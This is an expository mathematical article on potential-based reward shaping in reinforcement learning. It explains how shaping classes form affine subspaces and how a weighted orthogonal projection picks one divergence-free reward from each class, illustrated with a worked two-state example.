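# Choosing one reward function from each potential-shaping class by projection

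## What is potential shaping, and why do its terms form a subspace?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act in an environment so as to collect a large total reward. Whoever sets up the problem expresses the goal through a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. Many reward functions express the same goal. Some differ only in scale. Others differ by a potential-shaping term, which adds reward when the agent enters certain states and subtracts it when the agent leaves them, so that the changes cancel over a whole trajectory. Two reward functions that differ in this way rank all possible ways of acting identically, even when their individual numbers look unrelated.

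A canonical reward is the one reward that a fixed rule chooses to represent all the rewards that differ from it by shaping. Linear projections are natural rules of this kind because the shaping terms form a linear subspace of the space of all rewards.

### States, policies and returns

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for reaching state s' after action a in state s, a distribution over start states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R(s,a,s') that assigns a number to each transition. Here the sets of states and actions are finite unless stated otherwise, and a reward function has entries only for transitions that can occur.

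A policy is a rule for acting: for each state, a probability for every action. A run of the policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, whose return is the discounted sum

R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

With γ below 1, this sum stays finite even if the trajectory never ends. The expected return of a policy is the return averaged over the randomness in the start state, the policy and the environment. The value function V(s) is the policy's expected return when the start state is s.

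An environment with two states, x and y, is enough to illustrate nearly everything that follows. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other, and the chosen action always succeeds. A reward is a list of four numbers, one for each transition, in the order (xx, xy, yy, yx), where xy is the move from x to y. The discount factor is 1/2. The reward R = (0, 0, 1, 0) gives the agent 1 each time it stays in y. An agent that stays in y forever collects 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. From x, the best plan is to move to y, which gives no reward, and then stay there, for a total of 0 + 1/2 · 2 = 1.

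### What shaping does to returns

Designers often add reward to speed up learning, but the addition can backfire. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simplified version of a real case. A cyclist loses 1 per step and gets 100 at the goal. The designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. Riding in circles then yields more reward than reaching the goal, because the cyclist collects the bonus on part of each lap and gets no extra penalty for going the wrong way on the rest. The slides quote Randløv and Alstrøm, who encountered the real case in 1998. They had rewarded a learning agent for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away, and it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

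The repair is to charge for the way back. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward of each transition the term

γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it preserves the optimal policy, and the proof needs nothing beyond a sum in which neighbouring terms cancel. Over the first n steps of a trajectory, the shaping terms add this to the return:

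[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second contributes +γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes it away. Only the two ends survive:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Φ takes finitely many values, so for γ below 1 the first term goes to 0 as n grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of an infinite trajectory by exactly −Φ(s₀), regardless of the actions and random transitions along the way. Policies don't affect the start distribution, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same constant, −E[Φ(s₀)], and the difference between any two policies' expected returns is unchanged. By the same argument from a fixed start state s, shaping changes any policy's value function from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s).

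In the example, choose Φ(x) = 1 and Φ(y) = 2. The four shaping terms are −1/2, 0, −1 and −3/2, and the shaped reward is R' = (−1/2, 0, 0, −3/2). There are four policies without randomness, with these returns:

| Policy | From x, under R | From x, under R' | From y, under R | From y, under R' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay in x, stay in y | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| move from x, stay in y | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
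| stay in x, move from y | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| move from x, move from y | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Every return from x drops by 1 and every return from y by 2. These potentials are the best policy's values under R, so, as Klassen notes, its value under R' is zero everywhere. Under R' the right actions earn nothing and the wrong ones immediately earn a negative reward. It is hard to tell from the lists (0, 0, 1, 0) and (−1/2, 0, 0, −3/2) alone that they define the same problem.

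In a finite episode, the cancellation leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), so an agent could profit from ending in a state of high potential. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore require terminal states to have zero potential. A time limit can still end an episode in a state with nonzero potential. For a navigation task with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) bounds the leftover term by γ³²⁴ times the largest potential, or about 4 per cent of that potential.

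Infinitely many states cause a different problem, because the potential may grow at least as fast as the discount shrinks it. For example, suppose the states are the integers, steps only lead away from 0, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for a first step to the right and 0 for every other step. The potential Φ(n) = γ⁻ⁿ for positive n, and 0 elsewhere, produces exactly this reward as its shaping term, yet the reward makes going right better than going left. On the path to the right, the leftover is γⁿ · γ⁻ⁿ = 1 at every step, so it never shrinks to 0. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) uses a graph of this sort to show why the potential has to be bounded. A potential on finitely many states is always bounded.

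A learner can behave differently under the original and shaped rewards on its way to a good policy. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, one potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled so that the start has −1. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns at most 0.12 in shaping reward, while a step into lava, which ends the episode, earns 0.5 because the terminal potential is zero. Over the full episode, the discounted shaping rewards sum to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the task reward separates the two outcomes. But an algorithm that relies heavily on immediate reward can still be steered toward the lava. From here on, we call two rewards equivalent if they rank policies the same way. This equivalence also assumes that the potential stays fixed, a condition Bahrpeyma (2026) attaches to the classical guarantee when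 reviewing methods that revise the reward during training in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

### The shaping matrix and its image

A reward on finitely many transitions is a vector with one entry per transition, and a potential is a vector with one entry per state. Shaping turns the second kind of vector into the first, and it does so linearly, so a matrix G describes it. The row of G for a transition from s to s' has −1 in the column of s, γ in the column of s' and zeros elsewhere. If the transition leads from a state back to itself, the two entries fall in the same place and add up to γ − 1. For the two-state example:

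| Transition | Column of x | Column of y |
|---|---|---|
| xx | −1/2 | 0 |
| xy | −1 | 1/2 |
| yy | 0 | −1/2 |
| yx | 1/2 | −1 |

The product GΦ is the shaping term of Φ. For Φ = (1, 2), it is the first column of G plus twice the second, which is (−1/2, 0, −1, −3/2), as before. Jenner and colleagues call the map from Φ to GΦ the gradient, by analogy with physics, where the work along a path in a conservative force field depends only on the path's two ends. Their version differs from the ordinary graph gradient only by the factor γ.

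The shaping terms form a subspace because G is linear. If GΦ and GΨ are shaping terms, then so are GΦ + GΨ = G(Φ + Ψ) and cGΦ = G(cΦ). This shaping subspace is the image of G, which in the example is a plane through the origin of a four-dimensional space.

The shaping class of a reward R is the set of all R + GΦ, which is the subspace of shaping terms shifted to pass through R. Two classes that share a reward are identical, since R + GΦ = Q + GΨ gives Q = R + G(Φ − Ψ), which puts Q in the class of R. The classes are therefore parallel copies of one subspace, and every reward belongs to exactly one of them.

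If γ is below 1 and every state lies on a loop of transitions, the dimension of each copy equals the number of states. G has one column per state, and the dimension of its image is the number of columns minus the dimension of the set of potentials that G sends to zero, so it suffices to show that only Φ = 0 goes to zero. Suppose GΦ = 0. Then Φ(s) = γΦ(s') for each transition from s to s'. Following a loop of k steps from s back to s gives Φ(s) = γᵏΦ(s), and since γᵏ is less than 1, Φ(s) must be 0. Jenner and colleagues give this argument.

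That condition is slightly stronger than necessary. The result only requires every state to have at least one outgoing transition. In a finite environment, a path that never stops must revisit a state, so every state leads to a loop. Φ is zero on the loop, and applying Φ(s) = γΦ(s') backwards along the path shows that Φ is also zero at the starting state.

When a state has no exits, the subspace of shaping terms can have fewer dimensions than there are states. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two states and two actions, both of which lead from the first state to the second, and considers only the rewards r₁ and r₂ of those two transitions. Both rows of G are then (−1, γ), so shaping adds the same amount to r₁ and r₂, and the subspace has dimension one. Each class is a diagonal line in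 the (r₁, r₂) plane, and shaping preserves only the difference r₁ − r₂. Adding a self-loop with its own reward to the second state raises the dimension of the subspace to two.

In the running example, the shaping terms form a two-dimensional subspace of the four-dimensional space of reward functions. In larger environments they usually take up a smaller share of the space. A 10 by 10 grid in which the agent can stay or step in four directions has 100 potential values, one per square, and up to 500 transitions.

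When γ = 1, the subspace loses at least one dimension, because the shaping term becomes Φ(s') − Φ(s) and adding a constant to Φ doesn't change it. In the example, the two columns become (0, −1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which are negatives of each other, so they span a line instead of a plane. In general, the dimension at γ = 1 is the number of states minus the number of connected components of the environment, where two states are in the same component if a path of transitions connects them, ignoring direction.

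In the example, the missing direction is the constant rewards, because these are shaping terms when γ is below 1. A reward of c on every transition is the shaping term for the constant potential −c/(1 − γ), which in the example is −2c. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) makes the equivalent point that adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises all values by c and leaves every comparison between actions unchanged. The required potential grows without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1, no potential produces a nonzero constant reward, because shaping terms must then add up to zero around any loop. A constant positive reward per step does change behaviour in undiscounted tasks, because it favours long episodes.

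Undiscounted tasks also need a guarantee that returns exist. In Klassen's slides, every policy reaches an absorbing state with probability 1, and that state yields no further reward and must have zero potential. Fixing its potential at zero means that a constant can no longer be added to the potential function, so the space of shaping terms has one dimension for each of the other states.

### A test for pure shaping

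Given some reward, how can one tell whether it is nothing but a shaping term? The telescoping sum showed that the return of a shaping term along an endless trajectory is −Φ(s₀), which depends on the start state alone. The converse holds too. Suppose that under a reward F all endless trajectories from the same state s have the same return, and write −Φ(s) for that common number. Take any transition from s to s' and continue from s' in any way at all. The return from s is the reward of the first step plus γ times the return from s', so

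−Φ(s) = F(s,a,s') − γΦ(s').

Rearranging gives F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so F is a shaping term with potential Φ. Jenner and colleagues prove both directions, with the bounds that infinite state spaces require, and cite a similar lemma in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

For the two-state example the test boils down to two equations. From x, staying forever returns 2F(xx), and moving to y and staying there returns F(xy) + F(yy). From y the corresponding numbers are 2F(yy) and F(yx) + F(xx). If F is pure shaping, then

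F(xy) + F(yy) − 2F(xx) = 0 and F(yx) + F(xx) − 2F(yy) = 0.

Two independent equations in four unknowns have a plane of solutions. Both columns of G satisfy these equations, so that plane is the shaping plane. Shaping doesn't change the value of either left-hand side, and together the two values identify a reward's class. They are 1 and −2 for R = (0, 0, 1, 0), and also for its shaped version (−1/2, 0, 0, −3/2). The 1 means that an agent starting in x gains 1 by settling in y rather than in x. The −2 means that an agent starting in y loses 2 by settling in x rather than in y.

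The test has to run over trajectories because expected returns are not enough when the environment is random. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and a reward is 1 for reaching the first and −1 for reaching the second. This reward adds zero on average to every policy's return, but in general no potential produces it.

### Is anything else as safe as shaping?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward that is not potential-based, apart from multiplication by a positive constant, can make an optimal policy suboptimal for some dynamics and some original reward. In the example, adding ε to the reward for staying in x preserves the optimal policy under R as long as ε is below 1/2, because moving to y is still worth 1 and staying in x is worth only 2ε. But if the original reward is zero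 everywhere, all policies are optimal, and adding the same ε makes some of them suboptimal.

The 1999 proof, as Jenner and colleagues describe it, allows any action to lead from any state to any other. A designer normally knows more about the environment. For example, someone building a robot for a grid of rooms may not know where the walls are, but knows that the robot cannot jump across the building. One might hope that this knowledge allows further harmless additions to the reward.

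Jenner and colleagues describe partial knowledge by a transition graph, a list of the transitions that may happen. A decision process is compatible with the graph if it gives probability zero to every transition off the list. It may also give probability zero to transitions on the list. They call an added term F optimality-preserving if, in every compatible process and for every reward R, the optimal policies under R and R + F are the same. They prove that the optimality-preserving terms are exactly the bounded shaping terms if the graph has distinguishing actions, meaning that whenever a state has transitions to two different successors, two different actions can lead to them, one to each.

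The proof first sets R = 0. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, so every policy must be optimal under F, and F therefore gives them all the same expected return. This shows that a term that preserves the optimal policies for every reward also preserves the ranking of all policies. The proof then shows that F cannot depend on the action. If two actions could lead from s to s' with different values of F, then in a compatible process where both are certain to do so, a policy that chose the action with the lower value would not be optimal. Now take two endless trajectories from the same state and choose dynamics under which the agent can follow either one. If this would require one action to lead from a state to two different states, we can replace it in one trajectory with the distinguishing action, which leaves the return unchanged because F ignores actions. Since every action is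 optimal under F, the value of the start state equals the return along each trajectory. The return of F therefore depends only on the start state, so F is a shaping term by the test above.

The theorem needs some condition of this kind. If each state has only one action, there is only one policy, so every addition to the reward preserves its optimality, even though most additions are not shaping terms. The running example satisfies the condition because staying and moving are separate actions, so the theorem holds there even with the dynamics completely known.

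Two other changes can preserve optimal policies without contradicting the theorem. Doubling a reward preserves its optimal policies, but the theorem is about a single F that works for every R, and the term that doubles one reward will change the optimal policies of another. S'-redistribution shifts reward between the possible successors of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. It is harmless while the transition probabilities stay fixed, but can change which policies are optimal if the probabilities change. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) quotes a result of Skalse and Abate that, in one fixed environment, two rewards order the policies identically exactly when they differ by some combination of shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution. When every transition is certain, as in the two-state example, S'-redistribution changes nothing, so only shaping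 and scaling remain.

### Why pick one reward from each class?

One reason to choose a single reward from each class is to measure how far apart two rewards are. In reinforcement learning, the reward function is commonly learned from human demonstrations or preferences, and people want to know how close it is to the intended one. The straight-line distance between the two vectors is a poor measure of this. In the example, R = (0, 0, 1, 0) is at distance 1 from the zero reward, which is indifferent between all policies, but at distance √3.5, about 1.87, from its own shaped version R', which agrees with it about every policy. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward and a large multiple of it order policies the same way but can be arbitrarily far apart, while a tiny reward and its negative order them oppositely but can be arbitrarily close. Replacing each reward with the representative of its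 class before measuring removes the part of the problem caused by shaping. Scale needs a separate step, usually dividing by the length of the vector.

Another reason to choose one reward function from each class is to make rewards easier for people to read. Jenner and Gleave took a 10 by 10 grid world whose reward was 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere, altered the reward with several shaping terms, one of them random, and then searched the class for a potential that made the rewards as sparse as possible. The result was close to the original reward. The results were more modest for learned rewards, and in the grid world those learned from preference comparisons still looked noisy afterward. They concluded that the learned reward differed from the true one by more than potential shaping, since shaping could not remove the noise.

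Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, needs a way to choose among rewards that fit the data equally well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows for one standard formulation that shaping leaves the likelihood of the demonstrations unchanged, so the objective is constant across an affine subspace of rewards. The method adds a normalization to select one reward from that subspace.

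Shaping is older than such rules. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to Skinner's work on animals in 1938 and the mathematics to Porteus, who had a result similar to the 1999 theorem in 1975. For two decades after that theorem, people used potentials mainly to speed up learning. In 2020 Gleave and colleagues used the equivalence to compare rewards. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first maps each reward to a representative of its shaping class by averaging rewards over chosen distributions of states and actions. In 2022 Wulfe and colleagues introduced DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which also uses the environment's transition probabilities in the averages.

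Jenner and colleagues objected that EPIC evaluates rewards on transitions known to be impossible, and that DARD still uses transitions off the relevant distribution and can move a reward out of its class. Their alternative uses only the transitions of the graph and picks the divergence-free reward, whose weighted total out of each state equals γ times its weighted total into that state. In 2023 Skalse and colleagues widened the class to include S'-redistribution and defined a family of distances, the STARC metrics (for Standardised Reward Comparison), with upper and lower bounds on how much an agent can lose by optimizing one reward in place of another. By their analysis EPIC has neither bound. One of their representatives is a form of value subtraction, with the value function of a fixed policy as the potential. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*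 (2024) points out that the wider classes are affine subspaces too, so each has a well-defined smallest element.

Liu and colleagues have since used the rules for a purpose other than comparing rewards. They train a policy against an adversary that picks the worst reward from an uncertainty set around a base reward. Many rewards in such a set belong to the same class, and when gradient estimates are noisy, the adversary can move among them without making the policy's task any harder. Replacing each reward with its representative prevents this. The constant −E[Φ(s₀)], which has been harmless so far, matters here because the adversary compares returns under different rewards, and the constant differs from one reward to the next. They set it to zero by adding a common start state with potential zero.

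The small environment with the diagonal classes also shows that there is more than one way to choose a representative from a class. One rule sets r₂ to zero and puts the difference r₁ − r₂ in r₁. Another subtracts the mean of the two rewards from each. The first rule turns the reward (1, 0.5) into (0.5, 0), and the second turns it into (0.25, −0.25). Both results lie on the same diagonal, and the second is the point on that diagonal closest to the origin.

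## How does a weighted inner product select one reward from each class?

The mean-subtracting rule chose the point on the diagonal closest to the origin. The same idea works for any shaping class: choose the shortest reward in it. The answer depends on how much each transition counts towards length, so give every transition t a positive weight w(t) and define the inner product of two rewards as

⟨R, Q⟩ = Σ w(t)·R(t)·Q(t),

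where the sum runs over all transitions. The length ‖R‖ is the square root of ⟨R, R⟩, and two rewards are orthogonal if their inner product is zero. In matrix form the inner product is RᵀWQ, where W is a diagonal matrix that holds the weights and ᵀ denotes the transpose.

Jenner and colleagues require strictly positive weights so that only the zero reward has length zero. To exclude a transition, they delete it from the graph. They could have used unweighted sums for finite environments, but they point out that this would hide the choice of weights. With continuous states, a "uniform" weighting depends on the coordinates that describe the states, so someone has to choose the weights anyway. Unequal weights generally select a different reward, but the derivation is the same.

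### The least-squares problem

Every reward in the class of R has the form R − GΦ, since subtracting the shaping term of Φ is the same as adding that of −Φ. The shortest one comes from the potential that minimizes

‖R − GΦ‖² = (R − GΦ)ᵀW(R − GΦ).

This is a least-squares fit. It approximates R by a shaping term as closely as possible and keeps the error. At the minimum the derivative with respect to Φ is zero, so −2GᵀW(R − GΦ) = 0, or

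GᵀWGΦ = GᵀWR.

There is one such equation for each state, and together they are known as the normal equations. The matrix GᵀWG has one row and one column per state, which makes it expensive to handle in large environments. It is invertible whenever G sends only the zero potential to zero, because ΦᵀGᵀWGΦ equals ‖GΦ‖², which is then positive for every other Φ. For γ below 1, it is enough that every state has an exit. Solving for Φ and subtracting GΦ from R leaves PR, where

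P = I − G(GᵀWG)⁻¹GᵀW

and I is the identity matrix.

Multiplying out shows that PG = 0, so adding a shaping term to R doesn't change PR, and P maps every reward in a class to the same reward. That reward is in the class, because PR and R differ by a shaping term. Applying P again therefore changes nothing, so P is a projection as well as a canonicalization. Multiplying out also gives GᵀWP = 0, so PR is orthogonal to every shaping term under the inner product weighted by W, and P is the orthogonal projection for that inner product.

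If some nonzero potential has a zero shaping term, as happens at γ = 1, the best Φ is not unique, but GΦ still is. A pseudoinverse then replaces the inverse and selects the smallest of the best potentials. With equal weights, the formula becomes P = I − GG†, where G† is the pseudoinverse of G. *Representing Edge Flows on Graphs via Sparse Cell Complexes* (2023) uses the same expression GG† for the part of an undiscounted flow that comes from a potential.

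### Weighted reward out, weighted reward in

The equation GᵀWPR = 0 has a simple reading at each state. The column of G for state s contains −1 for every transition out of s and γ for every transition into s, so the entry for s gives

(weighted total of PR out of s) = γ · (weighted total of PR into s).

A self-loop counts on both sides. The shortest reward must balance in this way because, if the two sides differed, a small change of potential in the right direction would shorten it. Raising the potential of s by a tiny amount ε adds γε to every reward into s and subtracts ε from every reward out of s. To first order, this changes the squared length by 2ε(γ · total in − total out).

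Adding up the equations for all states shows that the selected reward has a weighted average of zero when γ is below 1. Each transition leaves one state and enters one, so the weighted total of the rewards appears on both sides, multiplied by γ on one of them. The total must equal γ times itself, so it is zero.

Take the two-state example with all weights equal to 1 and the reward (0, 1, 0, 0), which gives 1 for each move from x to y. The matrix GᵀG has 3/2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, and GᵀR is (−1, 1/2). The normal equations are

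(3/2)Φ(x) − Φ(y) = −1 and −Φ(x) + (3/2)Φ(y) = 1/2,

with the solution Φ = (−0.8, −0.2). Its shaping term is (0.4, 0.7, 0.1, −0.2), and subtracting this from the reward leaves

(−0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2).

The entries out of x sum to −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, and the entries into x sum to −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, so the outgoing sum is γ = 1/2 times the incoming sum, as the balance requires. The same holds for y, where the sums are 0.1 out and 0.2 in. The squared length has dropped from 1 to 0.3, and the other 0.7 is the squared length of the shaping term.

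The new reward values are quite different, but the agent's options still compare the same way. Under the original reward, an agent in x gets a return 1 higher by moving to y and staying there than by staying in x forever. Under the new reward, staying in x returns −0.8, and moving to y and staying there returns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the difference is still 1.

Because P is linear, the images of four simple rewards determine the image of every reward:

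| Reward of 1 on | xx | xy | yy | yx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xx | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| xy | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| yy | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| yx | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The reward for staying in y, (0, 0, 1, 0), projects to the third row, (−0.2, −0.1, 0.7, −0.4). Its shaped version, (−1/2, 0, 0, −3/2), projects to −1/2 times the first row plus −3/2 times the last, which is the same vector.

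### Divergence and the decomposition theorem

Jenner and colleagues reach the same reward through calculus. They treat the map from Φ to GΦ as a gradient and look for a matching divergence. In ordinary vector calculus, the divergence of a field measures how much flows out of a point, but with discounting it isn't obvious where a factor of γ should go. They settle this with integration by parts, which makes the divergence the negative adjoint of the gradient, meaning that the gradient becomes minus the divergence when it moves from one side of an inner product to the other.

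This requires an inner product on potentials too, so they give each state a positive weight ν(s) and set ⟨Φ, Ψ⟩ = Σ ν(s)Φ(s)Ψ(s). The divergence of R is then the only function on states that satisfies

⟨R, GΦ⟩ = −⟨div R, Φ⟩ for every potential Φ.

Inserting the potential that is 1 at s and 0 everywhere else yields an explicit formula:

(div R)(s) = (1/ν(s)) · [(weighted total of R out of s) − γ · (weighted total of R into s)].

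A divergence-free reward is therefore exactly one that satisfies the balance condition at every state.

The decomposition theorem states that every reward can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a divergence-free reward and a shaping term, and that these two parts are orthogonal. To prove this, note that a reward R is orthogonal to every shaping term exactly when ⟨div R, Φ⟩ = 0 for every potential Φ, which means div R = 0. Because the space of rewards has finite dimension, every reward splits uniquely into a shaping term and a reward orthogonal to all shaping terms. Rewards in the same shaping class differ only by a shaping term, so each class contains exactly one divergence-free reward.

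The Laplacian Δ, which takes a potential to the divergence of its gradient, gives a formula for the shaping part. If R = R' + GΦ with div R' = 0, taking the divergence of both sides gives div R = ΔΦ, so Φ = Δ⁻¹(div R) when Δ has an inverse. The usual graph Laplacian has no inverse because it sends constant potentials to zero. Jenner and colleagues show that the discounted Laplacian sends a potential to zero only if G does, so it has an inverse under the same condition as GᵀWG.

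The state weights ν have no effect on the result. Put them on the diagonal of a matrix N. The definitions then read div = −N⁻¹GᵀW and Δ = −N⁻¹GᵀWG, and therefore

Δ⁻¹ div R = (GᵀWG)⁻¹N · N⁻¹GᵀWR = (GᵀWG)⁻¹GᵀWR.

N cancels, leaving the solution of the normal equations, and the transition weights are the only weights that affect it. For the reward (0, 1, 0, 0) with ν = 1 everywhere, the divergence is 1 at x and −1/2 at y. Raising ν(y) to 5 changes the divergence at y to −0.1, but it also divides the second row of the Laplacian by 5, so the solution is still Φ = (−0.8, −0.2).

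With infinitely many states, the cancellation needs more care because ν also determines which potentials have finite length. The set of shaping terms must also contain the limits of its own sequences; otherwise a class may have no shortest member. Jenner and colleagues give sufficient conditions. The transition weight out of any set of states, and the weight into it, must each be at most C times the set's state weight, for some constant C. The weight of the transitions that stay within the set must be at least α times its state weight, for some positive constant α, which roughly means that every state has a self-loop. Together these conditions keep ν within constant factors of the outgoing transition weights. Any two state weightings that satisfy them therefore give finite length to the same potentials and lead to the same projection.

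### What discounting changes

At γ = 1 the theorem is part of the Hodge decomposition for graphs. This is the discrete counterpart of Helmholtz's theorem, which splits a vector field in space into a gradient and a divergence-free field. A flow on a graph assigns a number to each edge and the opposite number to the same edge in the other direction. *Helmholtz-Hodge Decomposition on Graphs* (2024) proves that the space of flows splits into mutually orthogonal spaces of gradients, curls and harmonic flows. *Decomposing force fields as flows on graphs reconstructed from stochastic trajectories* (2024) describes curls as circulations around triangles and harmonic flows as circulations around larger holes.

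The same computation is used here for rewards. When there is no harmonic flow, that work solves one sparse least-squares problem and takes the residual as the other component. *Signal Processing on Higher-Order Networks* (2021) also finds components of a flow by solving least-squares problems, and gets the harmonic part by subtracting the other two from the flow.

With discounting, a divergence-free reward loses a share of its total at each state, and the projection can remove circulation. Undiscounted shaping terms cancel around a loop, but for γ below 1 their discounted sum around a loop of k steps from s is −(1 − γᵏ)Φ(s), which can be any number. Suppose four states form a ring with a single transition out of each, and every step gives a reward of 1. At γ = 1 this reward is a pure circulation, and the projection leaves it unchanged. For any smaller γ, the matrix G is square and invertible,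 so every reward on the ring is a shaping term and its canonical representative is zero, which is correct because an agent on the ring has no choices to make.

The selected reward can jump at γ = 1. In the running example, the only shaping terms at γ = 1 are the multiples of (0, 1, 0, −1), and the projection turns (0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). For every γ below 1, constant rewards are also shaping terms, so the projection removes the average too. As γ approaches 1, the result approaches (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25). Treating a discount factor of 0.999 as 1 therefore gives a different canonical reward.

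Rewards also differ from flows in that the reward for moving from x to y does not fix the reward for moving back. For this reason, and because of discounting, Jenner and colleagues define the curl of a reward on what they call diamonds instead of triangles. A diamond is a pair of two-step trajectories with the same start and the same end, and the curl is the difference between their returns. For example, an agent in x can stay and then move to y, or move to y and then stay. The curl of R on this diamond is

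R(xx) + (1/2)R(xy) − R(xy) − (1/2)R(yy) = −(1/2)·[R(xy) + R(yy) − 2R(xx)],

which is −1/2 times one of the two numbers that identified the class of a reward in the test for pure shaping. Shaping terms always have zero curl, because both trajectories have the same ends and the same length.

Jenner and colleagues split rewards into two parts, but their definitions allow a split into three. Since every shaping term has zero curl, every reward in the image of the curl's adjoint is divergence-free. The divergence-free rewards therefore split into that image and the rewards with zero curl and zero divergence, the counterpart of harmonic flows. On undiscounted graphs this last part is often nonzero. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) uses a square of four nodes as an example. The square contains no triangles, so every flow on it is curl-free, but the flow around it is not a gradient.

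Jenner and colleagues prove that if γ is below 1 and any two transitions from the same state can continue to a common state one step later, then every reward with zero curl is a shaping term. If such a reward also has zero divergence, it is orthogonal to every shaping term, including itself, so it must be zero. The theorem therefore rules out nonzero rewards with zero curl and zero divergence in many environments, including the two-state environment.

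### The distance between two classes

Every member of the class of R has the form PR + GΦ, and the two parts are orthogonal, so by Pythagoras

‖PR + GΦ‖² = ‖PR‖² + ‖GΦ‖².

The right-hand side is smallest exactly when GΦ = 0. Jenner and colleagues use this to prove that the divergence-free reward is the unique shortest member of its class. In the example, the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) has squared length 1, its shaped version (−1/2, 0, 0, −3/2) has 2.5, and their common representative has 0.7. Skalse and colleagues use the same argument for a larger subspace that also contains the changes due to S'-redistribution.

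The same identity shows that the projection never moves two rewards further apart. Because P is linear, PR − PQ = P(R − Q), which is no longer than R − Q. Jenner and colleagues describe this property as being Lipschitz with constant 1. If a learned reward differs from the true reward by ε in the weighted length, their representatives differ by at most ε, as long as both differences are measured with the same weights.

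Other canonicalizations can magnify errors. One linear rule uses shaping to set the two rewards for staying to zero, which leaves only the rewards for moving and maps each class to a single member. It turns (1, 0, 0, 0), a reward of length 1, into (0, −2, 0, 1), which has length √5, about 2.24. The orthogonal projection shortens the same reward to length √0.7, about 0.84. The rule is an oblique projection because it removes the shaping subspace but leaves a remainder that is not orthogonal to it.

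Now treat each class as a single point. Classes can be added and scaled through their members, so they form a vector space of their own, called the quotient space. The natural distance between two of its points is the smallest distance between a member of one class and a member of the other:

min ‖(R + GΦ) − (Q + GΨ)‖ = min ‖(R − Q) + G(Φ − Ψ)‖ = ‖P(R − Q)‖ = ‖PR − PQ‖.

The minimum on the left runs over all pairs of potentials Φ and Ψ. The middle step holds because Φ − Ψ can be any potential, so the problem is again to find the shortest member of a class, here the class of R − Q. The distance between two classes therefore equals the distance between their orthogonal representatives. The classes are parallel planes, and the representatives are the points where a perpendicular plane through the origin crosses them. Representatives chosen by any other rule can't be closer together, because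 they also belong to the two classes.

In the example, the rewards (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, and their representatives are √1.2 ≈ 1.10 apart. The reward (0, 0, 1, 0) and its shaped version are 1.87 apart, but they have the same representative, so the distance between their representatives is zero.

The quotient space of the example has two dimensions, and the two numbers from the test for pure shaping serve as its coordinates. Let a = R(xy) + R(yy) − 2R(xx) and b = R(yx) + R(xx) − 2R(yy). The length of the representative is called the quotient norm, and its square is 0.3a² + 0.4ab + 0.3b². The square is 0.3 for (0, 1, 0, 0), where a = 1 and b = 0, and 0.7 for (0, 0, 1, 0), where a = 1 and b = −2.

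### Why squared lengths?

One could also measure the size of a reward by the sum of its absolute values, the L1 norm, or by its largest absolute value, the L∞ norm. Skalse and colleagues call a canonicalization minimal for a norm if it always selects a smallest member of the class, and they require canonicalizations to be linear. They prove that each weighted L2 norm, the kind of length used so far, has exactly one minimal canonicalization. They note that other norms might also have one, and that for some norms it might not be unique.

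Both possibilities occur in the environment with the diagonal classes, where two rules chose (0.5, 0) and (0.25, −0.25) from the same class. The absolute values add up to 0.5 for both rewards and for every point on the diagonal between them. Both rules are linear and minimize the L1 norm, so the L1 norm does not determine which to use. The L∞ norm has a unique minimizer in this class, (0.25, −0.25), which is also the reward that the equal-weight L2 norm selects.

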